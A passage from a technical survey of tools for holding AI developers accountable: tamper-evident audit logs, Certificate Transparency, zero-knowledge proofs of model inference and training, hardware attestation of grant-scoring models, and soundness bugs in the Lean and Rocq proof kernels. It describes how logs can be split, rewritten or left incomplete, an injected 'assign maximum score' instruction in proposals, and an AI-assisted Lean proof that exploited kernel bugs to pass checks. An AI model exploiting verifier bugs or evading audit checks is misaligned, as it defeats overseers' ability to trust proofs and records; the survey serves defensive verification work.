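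Concluding that the entry is genuine requires assuming that nobody can find collisions. Nobody has proved this for SHA-256. People believe it because many experts have tried to find a collision and failed, but such beliefs can be wrong. In 2017, researchers published a collision for SHA-1, an older hash function. A log that has to last for decades may therefore need to change its hash function. *Polymorphic Merkle Logs* proposes a design for this, with a machine-checked theorem that the log yields a standard Merkle tree for each function it uses.

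### Unaltered, append-only, consistent and complete

People often call a log "tamper-evident" or "verifiable" without distinguishing four properties it might have: nobody has altered its entries, it has only grown, everybody sees the same log, and it contains every event that it should.

The theorems above cover alteration and growth, provided the inspector has kept an earlier signed root.

Audit logs that reveal tampering do not guarantee that everybody sees the same log. A company could show its engineers a log with "safety test failed" as entry 2 and show a regulator another with "safety test passed" in its place. Both logs would have valid roots and could grow correctly, so the regulator could not detect the deception by checking its own log alone. It would have to compare roots with somebody who saw the other log. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would prove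 that the company cheated.

Outside witnesses can do this comparison routinely. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes a design in which independent cosigners check that each new root extends the previous one before signing it. Anyone who requires these signatures is protected from a split log as long as enough cosigners are honest.

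Showing that a log is complete is even harder. An event that nobody logged has no hash, so omitting it makes no check fail. Numbering the entries does not help, because the company numbers only the events it logs. Receipts are a partial remedy. In a receipt, the log's operator promises to include a particular entry, and if the entry is later missing, whoever holds the receipt can prove that the operator broke the promise. But this works only if somebody outside the company knew about the event and obtained a receipt, so it cannot reveal the omission of a safety test that a laboratory ran in private.

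An unaltered entry may still be false (see the first section), and none of the four properties rules this out. But preserving a false entry is useful, because a company that has signed it cannot quietly correct it when an investigation begins.

### Experience with Certificate Transparency

Browsers have relied on Merkle trees for years to protect web connections. A website proves its identity with a certificate from one of hundreds of certificate authorities. An authority that issues a false certificate can let an attacker impersonate a bank, and several authorities have broken the rules. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs. Independent monitors search these logs for false certificates, and they found several from Symantec.

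When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed receipt in which the log's operator promises to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Browsers typically require two or three receipts from at least two log operators. But a dishonest operator could issue a receipt and never add the certificate. No major browser checks for itself that the certificate was added, partly because asking a log about a certificate would reveal which website the user is visiting.

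In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) used Tamarin, an automatic tool for analysing security protocols, to examine whether Certificate Transparency guarantees accountability. Accountability means that if a browser accepts a false certificate, the available evidence must identify everybody responsible and nobody innocent. They proved that Certificate Transparency has this property if the log is honest, and found attacks if it is not.

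Treitz and Künnemann also analysed two extensions. In SCT auditing, Chrome users who have opted in send receipts to Google, which checks that the logs contain the certificates. With this extension, the proof no longer has to assume an honest log. It still does with gossiping, in which participants compare the roots they have seen, probably because comparing roots reveals a split log but not a certificate missing from every copy, which doesn't make any two roots differ.

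Tamarin assumes that hash collisions and forged signatures are impossible, and it analyses a formal description of the protocol, not the software that runs the logs. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols* (2023) uses another such tool, ProVerif, and has the same limitation. Its extended version also covers Certificate Transparency.

It would be hard to achieve as much with AI logs. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognise a false one. Millions of browsers also receive certificates with their receipts. Outsiders rarely know which safety tests a laboratory ran or what the results were, so they could not recognise a false entry or notice a missing one.

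### Log components with machine-checked proofs

*Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny* (Cassez, 2021) verifies an algorithm that the Ethereum blockchain uses to record deposits. Its tree can have more than 8 billion nodes, far too many to recalculate after each deposit, so the algorithm stores one hash for each of the tree's 32 levels and updates these hashes as deposits arrive. Cassez proved that this always gives the same root as building the whole tree, for any height and any hash function.

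This theorem shows that the calculation is correct, not that the log reveals tampering. It holds even for the toy function that Cassez uses in examples, hash(x, y) = x − y − 1, whose collisions are easy to find. For example, the lists 3, 6, 2, −2, 4 and 4, 7, 2, −2, 4 both have the root −12. Cassez also did not verify inclusion proofs or the compiled code that runs on Ethereum.

The Merkle tree in EverCrypt, a verified library of cryptographic code, comes closer to what an auditor needs. In *EverCrypt*, Protzenko, Parno and colleagues (2019) proved that the tree's code has no memory errors and meets its specification. They also proved its security property, that anyone who finds two different logs with the same root has found a collision in the hash function. The tree can add 2.7 million entries per second, and a blockchain uses it in production. Its users still have to trust the proof assistant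 F\*, the specifications and the compiler that translates the resulting C code.

*Logical Relations for Formally Verified Authenticated Data Structures* (Gregersen, Agarwal and Tassarotti, 2025) proves a more general result in Rocq. A programmer writes an ordinary data structure, such as a tree, and a library turns it into one program that produces proofs and another that checks them. If the checking program accepts an answer, then either the ordinary data structure would have given the same answer or a hash collision occurred. This covers Merkle trees and many other structures. The automatically generated proofs contain unnecessary hashes, so the researchers also verified a handwritten version for Merkle trees that omits them. The theorems are about a formal description of an OCaml-like language, so the OCaml compiler must still be trusted.

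*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) concerns short proofs that a Merkle tree was updated correctly. Its main arguments are checked in Isabelle, but they are only partly linked to the Rust program. The paper labels every theorem as machine-checked, partly machine-checked or proved only on paper, so readers are unlikely to confuse them. Papers on AI logs would benefit from the same labels.

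These proofs cover the calculations inside a log, but not how a company decides what to record, whether its disk has saved the record, or whether the company shows everybody the same root hash.

### When a decision counts as recorded

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) focuses on saving audit records to disk. It describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a prototype that checks requests to an AI system against a rule and records each decision. If such a program returns its decision before saving the record, a power failure in between can erase the evidence of something the AI system has already done.

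In its strictest modes, RuntimeGuard-AI V2 therefore works in this order:

1. It checks the request and assigns the decision the next number in the log.
2. It adds a record containing hashes of the request and the rule, but not the text of the prompt.
3. It asks the operating system to write the record to disk, and waits for confirmation.
4. It signs a receipt marked "durable" and returns it with the decision.

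A decision counts as durably recorded only once step 3 has succeeded. If that step fails, the program stops accepting requests so that the log has no gap. A faster, buffered mode skips step 3, and its receipts state that the record is not durable. Even a "durable" receipt is reliable only if the operating system and the disk did what they reported.

Beshane measured the overhead on an Apple M4 Pro with four threads and 2,048-byte prompts. The two strictest modes write to disk with different commands.

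| What happens before the reply | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check only, no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, possibly not on disk | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed record on disk (data only) | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Signed record on disk (full) | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for the disk to save each record makes the system more than 100 times slower than buffered mode. A 16-millisecond delay hardly matters when a language model takes seconds to reply, but 240 requests per second is too few for a popular service. Adding threads doesn't help, because the program saves records one at a time to keep them in order. Hashing is not the bottleneck, since building and signing a Merkle tree over 100,000 records took only 97 milliseconds.

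Beshane tested these guarantees but did not prove them. The tests include damaged records, missing numbers, repeated requests and forged keys. The paper acknowledges that the prototype cannot detect when a company signs two versions of the log, leaves out records before signing a root, or restores an older copy of everything.

### The "Right to History" and other AI logs

Zhang argues that people should have a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own computers. Agents submit their actions through the prototype, PunkGo. (Zhang calls it a kernel, but it is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) PunkGo stores the actions in a Merkle tree like those of Certificate Transparency. It processes most actions in about 1.3 milliseconds and handles about 400 per second.

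The paper states five guarantees, including that the log only grows and that it is complete, and gives a short written argument for each. Tests support the guarantees. For example, when Zhang changed an entry directly in the database, its inclusion proof failed. The paper describes PunkGo in one place as a "verified kernel", but machine-checked proofs were still future work.

PunkGo's completeness guarantee covers less than its name suggests. Agents run commands themselves and then report the results, so a command that an agent doesn't report leaves no entry. PunkGo also deliberately omits attempts that its rules forbid, although these might especially interest an investigator. And it checks only the format of a report, so if an agent reported that a failed command had succeeded, PunkGo would record the false report.

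Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, address split logs. Their system combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and publishes the roots on a public blockchain, so everyone sees the same ones. With one root for every 100 events, publishing costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. In their tests, the full system detected all edits, deletions, reordering and split logs. The researchers explicitly do not aim for completeness, and they warn that attackers who control the computer can write false new entries, although they can't change the published history unnoticed. The blockchain stores only the roots, so a company could still refuse to hand over the entries.

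Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives pen-and-paper proofs for a hash chain with signed entries. One theorem states that two different logs cannot have the same final hash unless somebody has found a collision. The proof has a gap when the logs have different lengths, and a proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step. The chain starts from a value of all zeros. If hashing an entry e together with this value gave all zeros again, a log containing e once and a log containing it twice would have the same final hash without any collision. Finding such an entry for SHA-256 should be even harder than finding a collision, and including the number of entries in the final hash would remove the problem.

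Kao calls this property "non-equivocation", which usually means that a company cannot show different logs to different people. The theorem does not rule out showing different logs, because the logs could have different final hashes.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes tamper-evident records in a broader design for controlling agents. Tallam tested part of the design and describes its main guarantees as argued, not formally proved.

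The table compares the six designs.

| Design | Protection if the company rewrites its log | Basis for the guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave (Nakrani) | None yet; publishing hashes is planned | Tested |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (Beshane) | Receipts and signed roots that others have kept | Tested |
| PunkGo (Zhang) | None yet; it can export signed roots | Proof sketches and tests |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Roots on a public blockchain | Tested |
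| Constant-size evidence (Kao) | Optional publication of hashes | Proved on paper, with a gap |
| Five-plane architecture (Tallam) | Tamper-evident records | Argued informally, partly tested |

None of the six has machine-checked proofs. Their developers could probably adopt a verified Merkle tree such as EverCrypt's without much difficulty, but this would not address split logs, missing events or false reports.

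A log also cannot establish which model produced an output. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 records whatever model name the caller supplies. An earlier version included a zero-knowledge proof, but Beshane removed it because it was a dummy unconnected to the logged decisions. The remaining signature shows only that somebody with the right key signed the record.

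## Proofs that a stated model produced an output

A log entry may state that model M gave output y for input x, but the company could have sent the request to a cheaper model, or an intruder could have replaced the reply. A cryptographic proof can tie the output to M's weights, and whoever checks it does not need to have the weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

> y = F(W, x, r)

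where F is the calculation, W the weights, x the prompt, and r a random seed that the company did not choose. The proof takes four steps:

1. The company publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds it to one set of weights. The root of a Merkle tree can serve as one.
2. It turns F into equations over a finite field.
3. For each request, it proves that it has numbers which satisfy all the equations and agree with the commitment.
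4. Anyone can check this proof with far less work than repeating the calculation.

### One multiplication and one ReLU

In a finite field with 101 elements, the numbers run from 0 to 100, and every result is the remainder after division by 101. Negative numbers wrap round too, so −12 becomes 89.

Suppose a neuron has weight w = −3 and input x = 4. Its sum is z = −12 and its output is y = ReLU(z) = 0. The multiplication becomes one equation:

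> w·x − z = 0

In the field, w is 98 and z is 89. The equation holds because 98·4 = 392, which leaves a remainder of 89.

This equation alone would accept some false products. For example, 20·7 = 140 leaves a remainder of 39 when divided by 101, so a dishonest company could claim that 20·7 = 39. Limiting weights and inputs to between −5 and 5 prevents this, because the product then always lies between −25 and 25. Sable, Solberg's proof system, uses a field with about 2³¹ elements. Sums inside a transformer can reach 2³⁰, so Solberg had to prove for every equation that its values cannot wrap around.

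ReLU needs an equation and two limits:

> y·(y − z) = 0,  0 ≤ y ≤ 31,  0 ≤ y − z ≤ 31

The equation holds only if y is 0 or z, and the limits rule out the wrong choice. Here y is 0 and y − z is 12, which satisfies both the equation and the limits. If the company claimed that y = z = 89, the equation would still hold, but 89 is above the limit of 31.

The company can prove a limit such as 0 ≤ y ≤ 31 using equations by writing y with five binary digits, y = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄, where b·(b − 1) = 0 for each digit b. Each limit needs six equations and the whole ReLU needs 13, compared with one for the multiplication.

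A verifier can check all the equations at once by multiplying each left side by a random number and adding the results. If every equation holds, the left sides are all 0, and so is the sum. If even one fails, the sum is still 0 with a probability of only 1 in 101. Sable draws its random numbers from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which makes it practically impossible for a failed equation to go undetected.

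The combination is still a sum with a huge number of terms. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the usual solution, a protocol called sumcheck. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a short polynomial, which halves the number of terms left, so a sum of 2³⁰ terms (about a billion) takes 30 rounds. The prover derives the random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, which turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later.

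### Why rounding and softmax are costly

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation in running a transformer, but it can be proved relatively efficiently because each entry of the result is a sum of products, which sumcheck handles directly. The steps between the multiplications take more computation to prove.

Without rounding, the numbers would grow from layer to layer until they no longer fit in the field. To divide 45 by 16 and round the result, the prover supplies the quotient 3 and the remainder 5, which satisfy 45 + 8 = 16·3 + 5. It must also prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 15, since otherwise it could choose a different quotient. Every rounded number needs a similar proof that its remainder is in range.

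Softmax uses exponentials, which are hard to express with additions and multiplications. Provers usually put all valid pairs of inputs and outputs in a table and prove that every pair in the calculation occurs there. Range checks also use such lookups. Proving a run of 16,384 tokens through the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B takes about 700 billion lookups.

The usual method counts lookups in the field, where the counts can wrap round to zero. With Sable's field, an invalid pair used exactly 2,130,706,433 times would then count as never used. Sable avoids this by splitting the lookups into groups of at most about 1.07 billion.

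Because floating-point results can vary between implementations, Sable proves statements about an integer version of the model. On a standard collection of text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original gave the highest probability to the same next token at 86.3% of positions. On two benchmarks of knowledge and arithmetic, integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The proof applies only if the company serves the integer version, and safety tests of the original don't strictly apply to that version.

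### Proofs for language models

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. Proving a reply one token at a time would have meant repeating this proof for every token, and *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token reply. Another system from that period took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Newer systems prove a whole sequence at once.

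Two much faster systems, Sable and FlashProve, appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, report its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

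| System | Model (parameters) | Hardware | Tokens per second | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 (13 billion) | A100 GPU | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB | 2.4 s (7-billion version) |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (124 million) | CPU server | 2.9 | – | 1–3.7 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | H100 GPU | 53 | 4.6–8.3 MB | – |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 | 141 MB | 19 s |
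| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | H100 GPU | 110 | 19 MB | 17 s |

The figures for the first three systems come mostly from Xia and colleagues, but zkLLM's checking time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems differ in hardware and security level, so small differences in speed mean little. However, FlashProve is about 40 times as fast as zkLLM, and the models they were tested on use a similar number of parameters per token. A newer GPU probably explains only part of this difference.

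Proving an output still takes much longer than running the model. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. FlashProve's overhead is about 70 to 95 times. It reaches its top speed by proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes, so the proof arrives well after the reply.

These systems also prove different statements. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the random choices among tokens, and the rule for when to stop. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser criterion. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that somebody has cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

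FlashProve hides the weights, while each Sable proof reveals a little about them. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that needs much less computation. The company commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along selected paths through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. The guarantee is weaker because an error elsewhere in the run could go unnoticed.

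### Proofs of training

A proof of training can cover the forward pass, the gradients and the change to the weights in every update. An early system, zkDL, needed less than a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

Researchers have produced proofs for steps of low-rank fine-tuning of language models, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, 1,000 steps would take nearly three days. The newer VFT takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and can combine the steps into one certificate for the whole run. None of the systems in the survey covers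 the full initial training of a large language model.

The main obstacle is the number of intermediate values. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total and must process the layers one at a time to fit on a single GPU.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. It doesn't prove the individual training steps, so the computation needed does not depend on how long the training took. The estimated proving time for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens is 131 seconds. The researchers calculated this by adding up measurements of separate operations on artificial data, not by timing a complete proof. The method cannot show how the company trained the model, since a model trained on stolen data could reach the same score as one trained on licensed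 data.

### Hardware attestation and grant proposals

An attestation relies on a signature from a chip instead of a mathematical proof. Some processors can run software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. The processor hashes the software it loads there and signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer has certified.

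Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies this to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and the scoring rules secret, because applicants could otherwise write for the model. But applicants want evidence that the agency used the model and rules it had approved. The design works as follows:

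1. The agency publishes hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software.
2. The processor loads these into the protected area and signs a statement of what it loaded.
3. A program outside the protected area hashes the applicant's file, removes hidden text and other invisible content, and hashes the cleaned version. It also reports anything that looks like an instruction to the model, such as "assign maximum score".
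4. Inside the protected area, the model scores the cleaned version.
5. The protected area signs a bundle containing the scores, the time, the hashes of both versions and the statement from step 2.

An auditor can then check the signatures and compare the hashes with the published ones. A human panel makes the final decision.

The model runs normally, so this approach avoids the very large overhead of a cryptographic proof. Bicakci expects some slowdown but does not measure it. But everyone has to trust the manufacturer's keys, the processor's firmware and the service that checks the statements. Bicakci warns that a hostile state could forge the statements, and that attackers may be able to learn secrets from the chip's timing or power consumption. The agency would also have a conflict of interest if it maintained the list of approved hashes itself.

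The cleaning in step 3 happens outside the protected area. If the agency dropped a paragraph there, the signatures would still be valid, and an auditor would have to repeat the cleaning to notice. The auditor would also need a complete log, because the bundle can't show whether the agency scored a proposal five times and kept the result it liked best.

Bicakci considered cryptographic proofs to require too much computation for models of the necessary size. That was reasonable in April 2026, but Sable can now prove 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a single GPU could process 1,000 long proposals in less than five days. The remaining obstacles are secrecy and length. A Sable proof applies to a specific prompt, which here would contain the secret scoring rules, so the agency could show the proof only to an auditor allowed to see those rules. FlashProve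 hides the weights but handles only 1,024 tokens per request, fewer than most proposals contain. Attestation is therefore still more practical for this purpose.

### Mistakes in the equations and the verifier

A cryptographic proof is convincing only if the verifier is sound. If the developers forgot the limits on y in the ReLU example, a company could claim that ReLU(−12) is −12, and every remaining equation would still hold.

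The proof system itself can also be faulty. In July 2025, the security company zkSecurity disclosed a soundness bug in Halo2, a widely used proof system that earlier tools translated neural networks into. According to zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, a single extra query could make the system unsound for certain unusual sets of equations. The developers of several widely used versions have since fixed the bug, which affected no known set of equations in production.

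Machine-checked proofs can rule out such mistakes, but only where the theorems apply. Succinct Labs' SP1 is a zero-knowledge virtual machine. Its equations describe the instructions of a RISC-V processor rather than one particular model, so it can prove that any program compiled for that processor ran correctly. In October 2025, Succinct and Nethermind, which does security work, announced that they had used Lean "to verify the correctness of the entire core" of SP1, and they listed 62 instructions.

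Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, reviewed the Lean code for the Ethereum Foundation. Each theorem concerns one instruction. For addition, it has this form:

> If a row of numbers satisfies the equations for ADD, is not padding, and matches the machine's state before the instruction, then the state after the instruction is the one that the official description of RISC-V requires.

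Gunton found complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions.

| Instructions | Claimed | Proved | What was wrong with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps, branches and related instructions | 10 | 7 | Two had no theorem; one theorem excluded valid cases |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished; one instruction had no theorem |

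The contradictory theorem concerned SLTI, which compares a number with a constant. Because of a copying error, the theorem assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof although it established nothing about SLTI. The equations for SLTI were right, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once the error was corrected.

Four of the six unfinished proofs also had the wrong specification. They compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the official description of loading one byte, so finishing them would not have verified those instructions.

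The valid theorems rest on four axioms. One assumes that an optional link between the machine and its host is off, and another assumes that SP1's memory protection is off. With that protection on, a row could describe an instruction that is not in the program. The other two state that a certain memory check always succeeds. Gunton considers this true for SP1, but Lean could not work through the loop needed to prove it.

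A larger gap is that the theorems cover single steps. Concluding that a whole program ran correctly also requires assuming that SP1 links the steps properly, that reading from memory returns what the program last wrote there, and that certain lookup tables are correct. Succinct stated these assumptions in its announcement. Gunton recommends proving a few theorems about the whole system, since readers cannot easily tell what many small ones prove together.

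Ordinary testing revealed an error in SP1. The instruction JALR adds two numbers to get the address of the next instruction, then sets the last binary digit to 0. If the sum is 9, the program should continue at address 8. SP1 did not set the last digit to 0, so it rejected 9 because it is not a multiple of 4. The Lean theorem did not reveal this error because it covered only sums that are multiples of 4.

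The JALR error prevented SP1 from proving some correct runs, but nobody could use it to prove a false one, so it affected completeness and not soundness. Succinct fixed it after Gunton's team reported it. Alex Hicks later found the contradictory theorem and the wrong specifications by having an AI agent list every theorem and question its assumptions. The announcement overstated what the code proved, although none of the findings in the review would have let an attacker prove a false claim.

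FlashProve's developers proved more general theorems in Lean, about the soundness, completeness and secrecy of the whole protocol. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The Lean verifier is slow, so users will normally run a C++ verifier, which gave the same answer as the Lean one on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

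The program that produces FlashProve's proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the model's weights, because their secrecy depends on how the program creates the proof.

### When the computation is an evaluation

A valid proof shows that the model with a given commitment produced a given reply, but the reply may still be false or harmful. Proofs about programs run in a virtual machine such as SP1 have the same limit. zkSecurity points out that if such a program has a bug, the verifier will accept the proof of its wrong result, and the public data may not be enough to find out what happened.

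The proof is more informative if the computation is a test of the model. In an attestable audit, which Bicakci names as the closest earlier work, a safety benchmark runs inside the protected area, and the signed result is the model's score. A cryptographic proof could also certify a benchmark score. FlashProve's default mode would suit multiple-choice questions, because each answer is a single token. Proving the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours on one H100.

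The commitment can then link a test to later use. If a regulator has a proof that the model with commitment C passed a test, and a user has a proof that a reply came from a model with the same commitment, the user knows that the tested model produced the reply. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports considerable interest in this application among participants, because evaluation results may no longer be valid once a company modifies its model. The auditor should choose the questions only after the company has published the commitment, so that the company cannot train the model on them.

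The computation could also establish a theorem about the model. For example, a company could run the program from an earlier section that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy, then use a zero-knowledge proof to establish that bound while keeping the network secret. *Certified but Private* (2026) is about zero-knowledge proofs of such guarantees. Nobody has such a program for a chatbot's honesty, so a company can prove only how the chatbot did on a particular honesty test.

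## When the proof assistant is wrong or the theorem says something else

The theorems about SP1 and FlashProve depend on Lean's kernel, and those about open-source libraries and xv6 depend on Rocq's. A kernel is a program, and a bug in it can make it accept a proof of a false statement. In 2026, people working with AI found such bugs in both kernels.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

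The Collatz conjecture is about a simple procedure. Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that repeating the procedure always leads to 1, and mathematicians have been trying to settle it for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that is false by definition. Any statement follows from `False`, so anyone could have used the bug to "prove" any theorem. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, posted a fix within an hour, according to de Moura's *Postmortem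 for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

The bug was in how the kernel handled nested definitions, in which a new kind of data refers to itself inside another kind. For example, a Lean user can define a tree as a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates these definitions into simpler ones. In some cases the translation dropped part of a definition before the kernel had checked it, so a malformed expression in that part could go undetected. Lean normally catches such expressions before they reach the kernel, but a Lean project can contain programs that run during the build and send definitions straight to the kernel.

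Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel dropped, but an unrelated bug made it accept the malformed expression in the disproof. Nanoda's developers had fixed this bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, but the disproof had passed an older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Some people suggested restricting the programs that run during a build. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or change the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

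### Other faults in Rocq and Lean

By March 2026, a researcher working with Claude had found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq. A bug that allows such a proof does not make existing theorems false, but it removes the reason to believe them until somebody rechecks their proofs with a corrected kernel. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) advises organisations that use Lean for security-critical software to recheck their proofs in this way.

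Some of Lean's bugs matter only if a malicious program runs in the same process as the kernel, where it can interfere with the kernel's data. Patrick Hulin found one of these with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug gave attackers no new opportunity, since a program running there has cruder ways of getting a bad proof accepted. Users can avoid this interference by exporting the finished proof to a file and checking it in a separate process, as the tool comparator does.

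The bug behind the Collatz disproof was more serious because exporting the proof did not avoid it. The malformed expression was part of the proof itself, so the same error occurred when the kernel read the proof from a file.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel. Two fixed soundness bugs that survive export, including the Collatz bug. Three fixed soundness bugs that do not affect users of comparator, and a fourth may have fixed another such bug. The other six made the kernel more robust or corrected mistakes that were not known to make it unsound. Daniel Selsam, who built Certigrad and was working at OpenAI, found six of the listed mistakes using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity.

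Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's usual check marks beside it. A bug in a function that handles text caused the check marks to appear.

### Smaller kernels

One way to reduce kernel bugs is to put less into the kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) observes that Lean and Rocq build rules for recursive data or functions into their kernels, and that these rules have caused a number of bugs. Isabelle, which Paulson created, and the related HOL systems instead construct recursive data and functions outside the kernel, from a few axioms about logic and sets, so a mistake in the construction cannot lead to a contradiction.

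Paulson compares the work this takes to breaking rocks, and acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Still, the July bug was in the kind of rule that Paulson would keep out of a kernel. Breitner thinks the theory behind Lean's nested definitions was always plausible, and that the complicated bookkeeping made errors likely. That is another reason to prefer a simpler kernel. In August, Breitner released a tool that builds any Lean data definition from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves correctly. Lean's developers are now simplifying the official kernel.

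### Are several checkers better than one?

De Moura argues that having a variety of independent checkers matters more than having a single flawless one. Any checker may have bugs, but a false proof would have to get past every checker, and independently written checkers are unlikely to share the same bug. Using several checkers requires the proof to exist as a complete file that programs other than the original proof assistant can read.

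The table applies this argument to the Collatz disproof.

| Check | What it is good at catching | Would it have stopped the disproof? |
|---|---|---|
| List of axioms used | Unfinished proofs and added assumptions | No |
| Comparator with Lean's kernel only | Programs that interfere with the kernel, and altered statements | No |
| lean4lean | Some bugs in the official kernel | No, it had copied this one |
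| nanoda, the version used | Bugs it does not share with Lean's kernel | No |
| nanoda, the corrected version | Bugs it does not share with Lean's kernel | Yes |
| con-leche, released later | Any false proof, if its own theorem applies to the running program | Yes |

People often rely on the list of axioms that a theorem depends on. Lean marks an unfinished proof with the word `sorry`, which it treats as an extra axiom, so a gap anywhere in a project shows up in that list. But a proof that exploits a kernel bug needs no extra axiom, and the axiom check showed nothing suspicious about the Collatz disproof.

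The case partly supports de Moura. The disproof needed two unrelated bugs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. But the disproof was constructed to fit both bugs, so they did not coincide by accident. Separate checkers protect well against honest mistakes. An additional checker makes more work for an attacker who can search each one for bugs, but it does not guarantee that the attack will fail. De Moura commented in July that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

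The number of checkers also matters less than how independent they are. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean that Mario Carneiro was proving correct, had the July bug because its treatment of data definitions followed the official kernel's. Carneiro's proof did not yet cover that part. According to de Moura, completing the proof would have revealed the bug.

Paulson is more sceptical of independent checkers, and said on 30 July that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared using them to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all six bugs that Selsam found. That is a success for independent checking, although someone had gone looking for these bugs, and they were not false theorems that people already believed.

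Lean's developers have since added more checkers, including verified ones. In October, de Moura announced a single command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote one of those four, con-leche, and proved it sound. The official kernel checked the soundness proof, so the argument is slightly circular, but the argument would fail only if the proof happened to depend on a bug in that kernel.

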